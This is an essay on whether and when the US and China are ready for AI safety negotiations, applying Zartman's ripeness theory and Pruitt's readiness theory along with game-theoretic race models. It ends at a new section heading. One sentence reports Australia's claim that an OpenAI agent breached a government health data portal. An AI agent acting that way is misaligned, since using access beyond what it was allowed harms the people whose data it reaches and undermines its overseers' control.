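# Preconditions for starting multilateral negotiations on AI safety

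## What is a precondition for talks, and when have talks started?

In international talks on AI safety, governments, sometimes joined by companies and independent experts, look for common ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A precondition is something a party demands before it will open such talks, or something the convener (the state, organisation or person that calls the talks) demands before admitting a participant. Governments, AI developers and civil society groups disagree about whether the talks should open now or wait until each party has shown it is ready.

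In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published a condition for it. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), Washington had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" discussions could take place. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three weeks later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed such a system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, which were part of a round of trade consultations, as candid and constructive. Whether talks had begun despite the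 condition depends on what counts as talks, which the word "substantive" leaves open.

### From first contact to a treaty in force

The lightest stage is contact, which can be a message or a conversation at a meeting about something else, as in those trade consultations. In an unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, experts or former officials from different countries meet without the power to commit their governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that such expert groups already discuss many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political.

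Prenegotiation settles whether to negotiate, about what, with whom and under which rules. Bloomberg reported that in July 2026 Chinese officials were still trying to find out what the agenda would be, partly so that they could decide whom to send. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the failure of the one earlier official round, in Geneva in May 2024, to who attended. They write that the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also attributes the failure to who attended, but describes the American team as diplomats and White House security staff with too little technical expertise behind them.

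In an official dialogue, government representatives exchange views and information. Negotiation of a text begins when they trade commitments and put them into words. They accept the wording by signing it, though national legislatures may still have to ratify the treaty. The obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it.

An official dialogue differs from a negotiation, though the two are easily confused. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China dialogue to be "not a negotiation at all". Each side would describe how it finds and reduces particular risks, and neither would adopt a safety measure only because the other had agreed to do the same. They cite the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On their reading, the two governments bargained over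 the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already held the policy for its own reasons. An official dialogue can therefore produce a joint statement without either side giving anything up.

Scholars disagree about when prenegotiation begins and ends, and Pantev's *Negotiating in the Balkans* (2000) collects their definitions. I. William Zartman says it starts when a party considers negotiating and tells the others so, and ends when they agree to formal negotiations or one of them drops the idea. Raymond Cohen uses the term only for contacts that prepare for a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold, since otherwise the whole history of a relationship might count. In November 2026, the United States and China had announced a dialogue but no negotiation of a text, so they were still in prenegotiation by Zartman's definition but had not entered it by Cohen's. Pantev found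 no proof that such differences matter much to practitioners.

Harold Saunders, a former US official, offers a more useful way to judge readiness. In his *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984), negotiation is the fourth step, after the parties define the problem, commit to a negotiated settlement and arrange the negotiation. Saunders thought that Arab-Israeli diplomacy had stuck at the first step. Three governments had put the Palestinian question at the centre at Camp David in 1978, but many others, including a later Israeli government, did not accept that this was the problem. The AI talks face a similar difficulty. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

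Governments can therefore be ready for one stage of talks and not for another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on US developers to slow the pace at the frontier, and according to the podcast, the US and Chinese governments both said no. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in the same month the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two governments were willing to hold an official dialogue but were still far from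 a text on limits.

### Four things that people call preconditions

The August condition was a demand by one party on another. The party making such a demand can soften or drop it overnight, and usually also claims the right to judge whether the other side has complied. Such demands are part of the bargaining, even if it has not officially begun.

A convener's admission test works differently, because the convener decides who may attend and need not be a rival of those who want to. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in the summer of 2026. The UN applied hardly any test for that meeting, inviting all 193 member states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not include China when government testing bodies launched it in November 2024.

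Others use "precondition" to mean a state of mind, which nobody can satisfy by handing over a document. Pruitt (2015) names distrust, defined as the belief that the other side is interested only in defeating one's own, as an obstacle to starting negotiation in severe and prolonged conflicts. Saunders held that before a party commits itself, it must judge that the present situation no longer serves its interests, that a fair settlement is available and that the balance of forces will permit it. Ripeness theory, which deals with the conflict as a whole, also rests on perceptions. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Ripeness Theory in Dispute Resolution* summarizes it as requiring that the parties be in a stalemate that harms them both and that they see a way out.

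The last of the four is practical capacity, a party's ability to carry out what it agrees to. A government that promises to limit the training of AI models needs laws that bind its companies, and other governments need some means of inspection or they will have to take its word. Asia Society finds a gap between expertise and authority in both the United States and China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has the US government's greatest expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot license a model or block its release. China has no evaluator with clear authority either. When leaders endorse talks without such institutions, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

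Strictly speaking, only the demand and the admission test are preconditions, since somebody imposes them and can lift them. The state of mind is readiness, meaning one party's willingness to negotiate, which comes from its motivation to end the present situation and its optimism that talks can succeed. The distinction matters when talks are delayed, because whoever made a demand can withdraw it, while missing inspectors take years to train. Asia Society hopes that the dialogue itself will push both governments to build the institutions they lack.

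### When is there anything to agree on?

Even willing and able parties will fail to reach an agreement if none suits them all. Whether an agreement suits a party depends on what that party would do without one, which negotiators call its walk-away alternative, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* defines a party's reservation point as the point at which that alternative becomes better than starting or continuing to negotiate. The distance between two parties' reservation points is the bargaining range. The Program on Negotiation calls a set of outcomes that is better for both parties than impasse a zone of possible agreement.

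Suppose that governments A and B discuss a rule under which each warns the other a fixed number of days before one of its companies releases a powerful new model. A would rather have no agreement than a warning of fewer than 10 days, because it thinks its testers would have no time to act and it would have exposed its own companies' plans for nothing. B worries about leaks and delays, so it would rather have no agreement than a warning of more than 30 days. Any number from 10 to 30 is better for both than no agreement, so the bargaining range is 30 − 10 = 20 days.

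A might gain a better alternative, such as an arrangement with its allies that yields much of the same information. If A will no longer accept anything under 40 days, the range becomes 30 − 40 = −10, and even skilled negotiators cannot reach an agreement until someone's reservation point changes.

In the earlier example, where the zone runs from 10 to 30 days, B could refuse to negotiate until A accepts a ceiling of 12 days. A could still gain from an agreement, but only between 10 and 12 days, so B would have secured 18 of the 20 days before the talks opened. If B demanded a ceiling of 8 days, A would refuse to negotiate, although many other numbers would have suited both. A refusal to meet a precondition is therefore poor evidence that no agreement was possible.

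In practice, the parties do not know each other's reservation points and are often unsure of their own. In Pantev's summary of Zartman, one use of prenegotiation is to let the parties learn what they would lose through concessions or failure before they make firm commitments, and another is to let each convince the other that it will reciprocate concessions. To join a dialogue without trades, a government need only expect to learn enough to justify attending.

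### What the talks could be about, and between whom

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent listed four aims for the new dialogue: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Xiao proposes starting even more modestly, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, but also proposes a wide agenda, from AI-enabled cyberattacks to the protection of children. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him on this point. The subjects below run roughly from the least to the most demanding.

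| Subject | What each party would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Name a contact point and report serious accidents or attacks | An office with the authority to pass on bad news quickly |
| Shared testing methods | Compare how it examines models before release | Staff who test frontier models, and rules on what they may reveal |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Agreement on which threats count |
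| Human control of military decisions | Declare that people will take them | A leader's word, which outsiders can hardly check |
| Red lines | Renounce certain uses or releases of AI | A minimum of trust, or a way to detect breaches |
| Binding limits on training | Cap or pause the development of the most capable models | Law that binds companies, and inspection |

Trump and Xi made some progress in Shenzhen on the use of AI in military decisions. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come up eventually, once the parties have rebuilt some trust.

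The parties also have to decide what to leave out of the talks. Bessent's September proposal did not cover US export controls on chips, and MacCarthy and Schonander would permanently keep export controls separate from AI safety talks. The two issues are harder to separate politically than on an agenda. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen summit.

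Most proposals put the United States and China first among possible participants because they lead in AI. Russia has at least shown interest. Vladimir Putin joined the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen and said that all three broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI. Smaller states have seats at the United Nations, and the G7, a group of rich democracies, included the heads of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) in its leaders' meeting at Évian in June 2026. Companies can also deal with one another directly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Civil society groups have no models or armies, and their claim to take part rests on their expertise and on the people they speak for.

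### Wait, or begin?

Those who want readiness first argue that early talks damage trust. The parties arrive with incompatible ideas of the problem, the meeting goes badly, and each side takes the failure as proof of the other's bad faith, which makes a second attempt harder to defend at home. Pantev reports Saunders's view that negotiations are certain to fail when the parties share no definition of the problem. The argument is strongest for negotiations over a text, where a party can lose something by making a concession, and weaker for exchanges of testing methods.

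Their opponents reply that waiting lets the least willing party decide when talks start. If everyone must be ready, a government that prefers no rules can block them by remaining unready, without ever openly refusing. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing more capable models. Opponents of waiting also doubt that a government can judge its readiness well without taking part in talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which it would want before deciding how far to go.

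## When do parties to a conflict become ready to negotiate?

The case for waiting assumes that something will eventually make an unwilling party willing to negotiate. Most of what scholars know about such changes comes from wars, in which enemies sometimes accept terms much like those they rejected years earlier. Zartman's 1985 theory of ripeness is one of the most influential explanations. Dean Pruitt, an American social psychologist, later adapted it into a theory of each party's readiness.

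Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, explains settlements by their timing. He argues that parties settle when each has tried to get its own way, has failed, and finds its position painful. They then take up proposals that have usually been around for a long time. Many scholars focus instead on the terms, and assume that parties settle once somebody finds a formula that suits both. Zartman doesn't deny that the terms matter, but he thinks good terms are fruitless until the moment is ripe. A bargaining range can therefore exist for years without anyone exploring it.

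### A stalemate that hurts both sides

Zartman's theory starts from the mutually hurting stalemate. Each side tries to win by its own efforts, usually by escalating. Eventually neither can escalate to victory, and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. Each then starts looking for an alternative.

Zartman describes this in game theory terms as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. The illustrative payoffs below are for one party, and its opponent's are the same.

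| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It holds out and the opponent concedes | 18 | 18 |
| Both concede | 12 | 12 |
| Both hold out | 6 | −6 |
| It concedes and the opponent holds out | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by holding out, whatever its opponent does. It gets 18 rather than 12 if the opponent concedes, and 6 rather than 0 if the opponent holds out. Both sides therefore hold out and get 6 each, although they would get 12 each if both conceded. If the deadlock becomes so painful that it is worth −6 to each side, a party whose opponent holds out does better to concede and get 0. But each would still much prefer the other to concede first, so the stalemate may last a long time.

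A catastrophe can cut this waiting short. Zartman means a disaster that is approaching, has recently happened or was narrowly avoided, and that gives the parties a deadline or shows them how much worse things could get. According to Gunter (2011), in *The Combined Ripeness Model*, Zartman's original definition tied the stalemate to a catastrophe, but he later treated the catastrophe as helpful rather than necessary. In South Africa, the government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, negotiated from 1990 to 1994 more because both feared a future catastrophe than because of the casualties at the time.

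In El Salvador, both sides learned from one battle that they could not win. In November 1989 the rebel FMLN launched the largest offensive of the civil war and fought its way into the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later wrote that the rebels learned they could not spark a popular uprising, while the country's elites learned that the army could not defend them. Reaching that point took longer in Angola. Chester Crocker, the US assistant secretary of state for Africa, had worked for years towards a withdrawal of Cuban and South African troops from the region. He did not bring Angola, Cuba and South Africa together in London until 1988, as heavy fighting settled into a draw.

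De Soto and Crocker were both describing what the parties had come to believe, and in Zartman's theory that belief alone determines whether there is a hurting stalemate. Leaders who think they are in one are in one, even if their evidence is flimsy, and a stalemate that looks obvious to everyone else doesn't count until they believe it too. Heavy losses make the belief more likely, and a mediator can encourage it. In the autumn of 1995 Richard Holbrooke, the American envoy to the Bosnian war, told President Izetbegović that his side had probably conquered as much as it could, and that he would be gambling with his nation's destiny if he fought on.

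### A way out, and something to gain

Zartman adds that parties must also perceive a way out of the stalemate, since otherwise they have no alternative to pursue. They need not have a particular solution in mind, but each must sense that a negotiated one is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for it. Zartman calls the expectation that the other side will repay concessions with concessions "requitement". In the game of chicken, this expectation lets both sides concede together and get a payoff of 12 each.

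Zartman calls ripeness a necessary but not sufficient condition for negotiations to begin. Without it, the parties will not seriously look for an agreement, but a ripe moment can pass unused. Either the parties or a mediator must seize it, and if they delay, the parties may lose faith in a settlement or start hoping to win again. Zartman thinks the moment was brief in Bosnia and longer in Angola. He does not claim to predict when a ripe moment will come or whether the talks that follow will succeed.

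At first Zartman also required a valid spokesman for each side, someone who could speak for it and make it comply. He later dropped this from the definition because it concerns how a party is organised rather than what it perceives, though he still thinks productive talks need such a person. Richard Haass, an American foreign policy scholar, puts more weight on leaders. In Gunter's summary, Haass requires that both sides want an agreement and accept the process for reaching it, and that their leaders can persuade their followers that the agreement serves the national interest. The leaders must also be either strong enough to compromise or too weak to avoid it. Zartman objects that this does not clearly separate ripeness from resolution. He has a point, since parties that already want the same agreement have done much of the negotiating.

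Stephen Stedman's study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe also complicates Zartman's account. According to Zartman, Stedman found that not every party had to perceive a hurting stalemate, that a party's foreign patrons might perceive it instead, and that the military men on each side mattered most. All the parties could also expect the way out to bring them victory, though some were bound to be wrong. Parties can thus agree to talk while expecting incompatible outcomes.

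Zartman concludes from his theory that if pain leads parties to negotiate, preventive diplomacy has poor prospects, and the way to ripen a conflict is to let it get worse. This is awkward for anyone who wants an agreement before the harm occurs, as many do with AI. Zartman wanted to find a second way into negotiation, which he calls a mutually enticing opportunity, where the parties are attracted by a prospective gain. He found few examples. One was the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East in the early 1990s, which followed a deadlock that was tiring rather than painful. Some boundary disputes in which the neighbours preferred to develop the area together may be others.

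Enticement has a clearer role once talks are under way. Parties that negotiate only to stop the pain may drop out when it eases, and any agreement they reach is likely to be unstable. Negotiators therefore have to develop the parties' vague sense of a way out into a future they want. Zartman cites the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, which he says suspended the violence but went no further because the negotiations had not developed such a future.

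### From ripe conflicts to ready parties

Under Zartman's definition, a conflict is either ripe or not, and ripeness applies to both sides at once. Pruitt's readiness theory, set out in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005), replaces this joint condition with variables that can differ between the parties and change over time. The more ready a party is, the more likely it is to propose or accept talks.

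Readiness depends on motivation and optimism. A party becomes more motivated to end the conflict as it sees that it is not winning, and more still if it is losing, or if the costs and risks have become intolerable. *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution* (Cantekin, 2016) lists Pruitt's three sources of optimism: the party has lowered its aspirations to something achievable, believes the other side also wants to escape the conflict, and can see an acceptable agreement taking shape.

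According to Cantekin, Pruitt combines motivation and optimism by multiplying them. Pruitt gives no formula in his 2015 article, but he says that a party with no wish to end the conflict will discount any grounds for optimism, which fits this reading. Such a party may even take a conciliatory gesture as a sign of weakness and fight harder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each variable runs from 0 to 1 and that a party will negotiate once the product reaches 0.30.

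| Party | Motivation | Optimism | Product | Negotiates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, worn down and fairly hopeful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B, fairly comfortable and very hopeful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Yes |
| C, worn down and almost without hope | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | No |

B's optimism makes up for its weak motivation. C's optimism is so low that its score would reach only 0.10 even if its motivation rose to the maximum of 1. Averaging C's current values would give it a much higher score of 0.45. Multiplication keeps Zartman's idea that both elements are necessary, while letting a party with a lot of one manage with less of the other.

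Pruitt adds that a party needs less readiness for exploratory contacts than for full negotiation. If the threshold for a secret conversation is 0.05, C will take part in one. If the conversation raises C's optimism from 0.1 to 0.4, its product becomes 0.32 and it will negotiate. A party that is not yet ready to negotiate may therefore be willing to hold exploratory contacts, and these can make it ready.

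States and rebel movements contain people who disagree, so Pruitt also looks inside each party. He imagines a political spectrum that runs from the hawks on one side, through the moderates and doves of both, to the hawks on the other. The people who are ready to negotiate form a "central coalition" across the divide, and the broader this coalition is, the riper the conflict. If the extremists on one side are well organised or armed, the coalition on that side must be broad enough to absorb or neutralise them, or they will wreck the talks or the agreement. A leader who is personally ready to negotiate may therefore be unable to bring along enough of his own side.

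### How optimism grew in three conflicts

In *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (2015), Pruitt compares three ethnic conflicts that ended in negotiated settlements. The Oslo talks of 1993 settled the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for seven years, a multi-party forum settled the South African conflict over apartheid, also in 1993, and the parties in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement in 1998. Pruitt built a chronology of each case from the available books and articles, plus three interviews for Northern Ireland. He then used several existing theories to pick out the important events and traced what probably caused them.

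In each case the main source of optimism was secret, informal communication before negotiation began. Norwegian hosts brought Israeli academics close to their government together with officers of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). After five meetings in about four months, the Israeli government was optimistic enough to send diplomats. An executive of a British mining company chaired similar meetings in England for three years, between ANC officers and white South African academics close to their government. The government then recognised the ANC and freed political prisoners. In Northern Ireland the main channel ran through intermediaries for about nine years. Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), talked to the moderate nationalist SDLP, which talked to Irish officials, who talked to the British government.

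In all three conflicts, the conversations began with the parties explaining their goals and fears, until each believed that the other was serious about ending the conflict and would make concessions to do so. For example, the ANC's representatives wanted an end to apartheid and equal votes for all. The white academics did not reject this, but worried about the army, the economy and the rights of whites under majority rule, and the ANC reassured them on most of these points. In each conflict, the parties then outlined the later agreement in more detail than is usual before negotiations. Pruitt thinks they needed the detail because severe distrust had made them doubt that any middle ground existed.

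Each pair of adversaries also had at least one more secret channel, with different people at both ends. Nelson Mandela, while still a prisoner, had about 50 conciliatory meetings with members of the South African government. Israel's prime minister and the PLO leader, Yasser Arafat, used two intermediaries to confirm what their representatives were hearing in Norway. Hearing the same message through two channels made it more believable and suggested that it had wide support on the other side. A second channel also let contact continue if the other failed. When a reporter exposed the link between British intelligence and Sinn Féin's deputy leader, the embarrassed leaders shut it down, but the longer chain continued to work.

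Pruitt argues that progress was slower in Northern Ireland because the parties had less to offer each other. White South African leaders needed the ANC to calm the townships and persuade foreign governments to lift sanctions, and the ANC needed white cooperation to get a new political order. The Israeli government and the PLO each hoped the other would help it against Hamas, the rising Islamist movement. The British and the unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, did not need Sinn Féin and the IRA as much, because those groups could offer them only an end to the attacks.

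An experiment that Pruitt published in 1967 supports this explanation. Pairs of students repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma for money, earning 12 units each if both cooperated and 6 each if neither did. For some pairs, he presented cooperation as giving 12 to the partner and nothing to oneself, and refusal as keeping 6 for oneself. For others, cooperation gave 6 to each player, while refusal gave 12 to oneself and took 6 from the partner. The total payoffs were the same in both versions, but students overwhelmingly cooperated in the first, where their gains seemed to depend on their partner's help, and overwhelmingly refused in the second, where they seemed to gain most by harming the partner. Pruitt concludes that a third party should try to convince adversaries that they need each other.

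Pruitt's three cases support starting early less strongly than they appear to. All three conflicts ended in agreement, so comparing them cannot show how often secret contacts fail. Pruitt developed readiness theory while studying Oslo, so that case cannot test the theory, and he calls his conclusions tentative. He also found that both sides in every case were motivated to end the conflict and under outside pressure to do so. The secret contacts gave optimism to parties that already had reasons to stop fighting, and nothing in the three cases suggests that contacts would have given them those reasons.

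Schiff (2013) found a different sequence in Aceh, where a peace agreement in 2005 ended a 30-year conflict between the Indonesian government and a separatist movement. Before the negotiations, both parties' motivation rose significantly, but the government's optimism rose only moderately and the rebels' did not rise at all. Optimism increased significantly on both sides only once they were negotiating. The rebels apparently entered the talks because they badly wanted the conflict to end. In contrast, the peace process of 2001 to 2004 between the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers, which *On success and failure* compares with Aceh, produced no agreement.

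### Is ripeness a circular idea?

Marieke Kleiboer and several other scholars have called Zartman's theory a tautology. If the only evidence that a conflict was ripe is that talks began, then the claim that talks require ripeness is true by definition and explains nothing. Zartman replies that these critics confuse ripeness with its results. An observer can look for ripeness without knowing whether talks began, in what leaders say about pain and deadlock, in casualties and costs, and in signs that leaders think the other side is willing to make a deal. Kleiboer proposed the term "willingness" instead. Zartman answers that this keeps the perception but drops the stalemate that causes it.

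His reply counters the crude form of the charge, because someone could in principle record these signs before any talks and see what follows. But much of his evidence comes from the memoirs of successful mediators, who wrote knowing the outcome. Diplomats on the spot do not always agree about whether the parties are ready. James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and reported that the parties to the Yugoslav conflict did not yet feel enough urgency for a serious dialogue. Holbrooke later called this a crucial misreading.

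Statistical studies face a related difficulty. Schrodt, Yılmaz and Gerner (2003, cited in Cantekin) studied conflicts in the Middle East, the Balkans and West Africa, and described the hurting stalemate as a long period of violence that neither side is likely to escape by winning. Researchers can look for such periods in records of events, but Zartman defines the stalemate by what leaders perceive. A long and bloody deadlock that does not lead to talks therefore does not refute him, because the leaders may not have perceived the stalemate.

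A more serious problem is that Zartman's claim covers only sincere negotiations. Parties also talk to rest and rearm or to satisfy outsiders, and he allows that such talks can begin without ripeness. In *False Readiness*, Schwartz and Gilboa also reject the assumption that parties who enter negotiations must want an agreement. The distinction is realistic, but it lets a defender of the theory dismiss any talks that begin in an unripe conflict as insincere. Zartman admits that sincerity is hard to judge at the outset, but a fair test would have to establish it from evidence other than the outcome of the talks.

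Other critics doubt the theory's practical value. John Paul Lederach, a peacebuilding practitioner, calls ripeness a rear-view mirror, and Pruitt concedes that both theories are better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting future ones. Both theories also assume that a conflict has two sides. Gunter, writing in 2011 about the war in Afghanistan, asks whether the United States, its NATO allies and the Afghan government would all have had to feel a hurting stalemate or whether one of them would have been enough, which the theory doesn't resolve. But Connolly and Doyle, in *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, apply a refined version of the theory to the 1973, 1985 and 1998 agreements in Northern Ireland and conclude that the concept remains useful.

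Crocker, whose work in Angola is one of Zartman's main examples, thought mediators should stay involved even when a conflict was not ripe for negotiation. He thought that recognizing this helped them identify the obstacles and manage the conflict in the meantime. He advised mediators to offer the parties fresh ideas without getting stuck in details, set up an acceptable way of negotiating, and become an indispensable channel. So even under Zartman's theory, mediators have much to do before formal talks while they wait for ripeness.

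### When pain hardens resistance

Pressure can also make a party less willing to talk. People normally try harder when they meet opposition, and they think worse of whoever is hurting them. Parties that Zartman calls "true believers" see their suffering as proof that their struggle is just. He gives the example of Iran, which held American diplomats hostage from 1979. Washington thought pressure would make Iran negotiate, but Tehran took it as a sign that the United States had not repented, which ruled out an arrangement. He also writes that for Iraq, holding out against American pressure in the Gulf War of 1990–91 was itself a kind of victory.

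Zartman answers that the theory allows for some resistance, since the parties must try to break out of a stalemate before they accept that they are in one. He admits that the theory doesn't indicate when they will give up. He concludes that even true believers have material needs, so negotiations with them take longer but do come. He may be right, but he sets no limit on how long anyone should wait.

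Readiness theory better explains how pressure can make a government less ready to negotiate. Suppose new sanctions raise a government's motivation to end the conflict from 0.5 to 0.8, but also convince it that its opponent wants to destroy it, which lowers its optimism from 0.5 to 0.2. Its readiness, the product of the two, drops from 0.25 to 0.16. Whoever applies the pressure would therefore have to signal that a settlement is still available. In the hostage crisis, President Carter kept negotiation open as an option and eventually succeeded, though Zartman thinks this may owe more to the hostages' declining value to Iran.

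Some mediators create the stalemate themselves. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO bombing of Serb positions and a Croatian offensive that was driving the Serbs back together produced the deadlock that Holbrooke used. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States armed Israel to keep it in the fight. Zartman calls this role "manipulation" and warns that it endangers a mediator's neutrality and, with it, usefulness. A manipulator can also make agreement more attractive, as Henry Kissinger did with American aid when Israel and Egypt negotiated their second disengagement in Sinai.

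Coercion raises a doubt about whether ripeness is necessary. The bombing in Bosnia arguably ripened the conflict by adding to the pain, but Pruitt accepts that overwhelming pressure from outsiders can push a party into negotiation even when it has no optimism about the result. Such a party does not perceive a way out, which Zartman considers necessary for ripeness. Cantekin describes a possible example from the border between Djibouti and Eritrea, where fighting broke out in June 2008. Two years later, Qatar brought both governments into mediation. Kevin Frank, who studied the dispute, found it difficult to attribute either motivation or optimism to Eritrea. The mediation brought a period of peace, but the parties had not concluded a final agreement when Cantekin wrote in 2016.

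Kyle Beardsley's research on mediation, which Cantekin also reports, suggests why such results may not last. An outsider can improve the chances of peace in the short term by adding incentives and guarantees and giving leaders political cover for concessions. But this may worsen the chances in the long term, because the incentives run out and the parties have learned less about what each would accept without them. Some parties also use the talks to stall while they look for an advantage.

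## Does ripeness theory apply to a technology race?

Zartman and Pruitt drew most of their evidence from wars and violent ethnic conflicts, in which people were already dying when someone proposed talks. Competition over advanced AI has produced no comparable losses, and both leading governments expect to gain from it. The original form of ripeness theory fits this competition badly, though two of its ideas, a way out and a catastrophe that changes minds, may still apply.

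### No deadlock, and little pain so far

In a hurting stalemate, both sides believe that they cannot win by trying harder. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to believe this about AI, so neither has much reason to stop racing. "We are leading China, and all others," Trump wrote in September 2026, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and he has repeatedly said that the country that leads on the technology "wins". Chris McGuire told a panel that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

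In a war, a failed offensive can persuade a party that fighting on is pointless, as happened in El Salvador. A setback in a race may have the opposite effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Governments may react differently from experimental participants, but if they react similarly, a setback will make them hurry rather than negotiate.

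Most of the harm from AI is also still in the future. This does not rule out ripeness, since Zartman accepts an approaching catastrophe as a reason to negotiate. He suggests that parties perceive a stalemate either early, while the conflict is mild and they can start solving problems fairly easily, or late, when it has become intense. AI might be an early case, but he admits that scholars have hardly studied early settlements, so the theory offers little evidence about the kind of case most relevant to AI.

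Some of the harm from the race falls on countries outside it. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own) had breached a government health data portal. Australia cannot end a race between the United States and China. Under Zartman's definition, the harm to Australia makes the conflict riper only if the racing governments come to feel it as their own.

The definition also assumes two parties. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes. Even if American and Chinese leaders both felt stuck, they would have to consider whether others would continue the race.

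### When does restraint pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show that the usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. What would get talks started depends heavily on whether it is one. The tables below compare a prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game. Each state ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's rank comes first.

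**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the assurance game, a state still races if it expects the other to race. But if the other holds back, the state does best by holding back too, because it thinks that even winning a dangerous race is worse than not having one.

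The outcome of an assurance game therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the ranks are treated as actual payoffs and A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is the better choice for A when p exceeds one half.

In Pruitt's terms, states in an assurance game are already motivated and lack only optimism. Expert meetings and exchanges of test results might create that optimism, as secret contacts did in his three cases, so these states could make progress through the kind of dialogue without trades that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has even more to gain by racing. Such states can still be ready to negotiate, since both prefer mutual restraint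 (3) to mutual racing (2), but only over an agreement they can enforce through inspection and penalties.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to develop AI increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes the opponent more likely to race. They do not accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which leaves out the last effect because it treats the rival's choice as given. If they are right, racing is not in a state's own interest. But leaders act on their own ranking of the outcomes, and two governments may rank them differently. If government A has the preferences of the assurance game and government B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A will race too because it expects B to.

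### A model of the race

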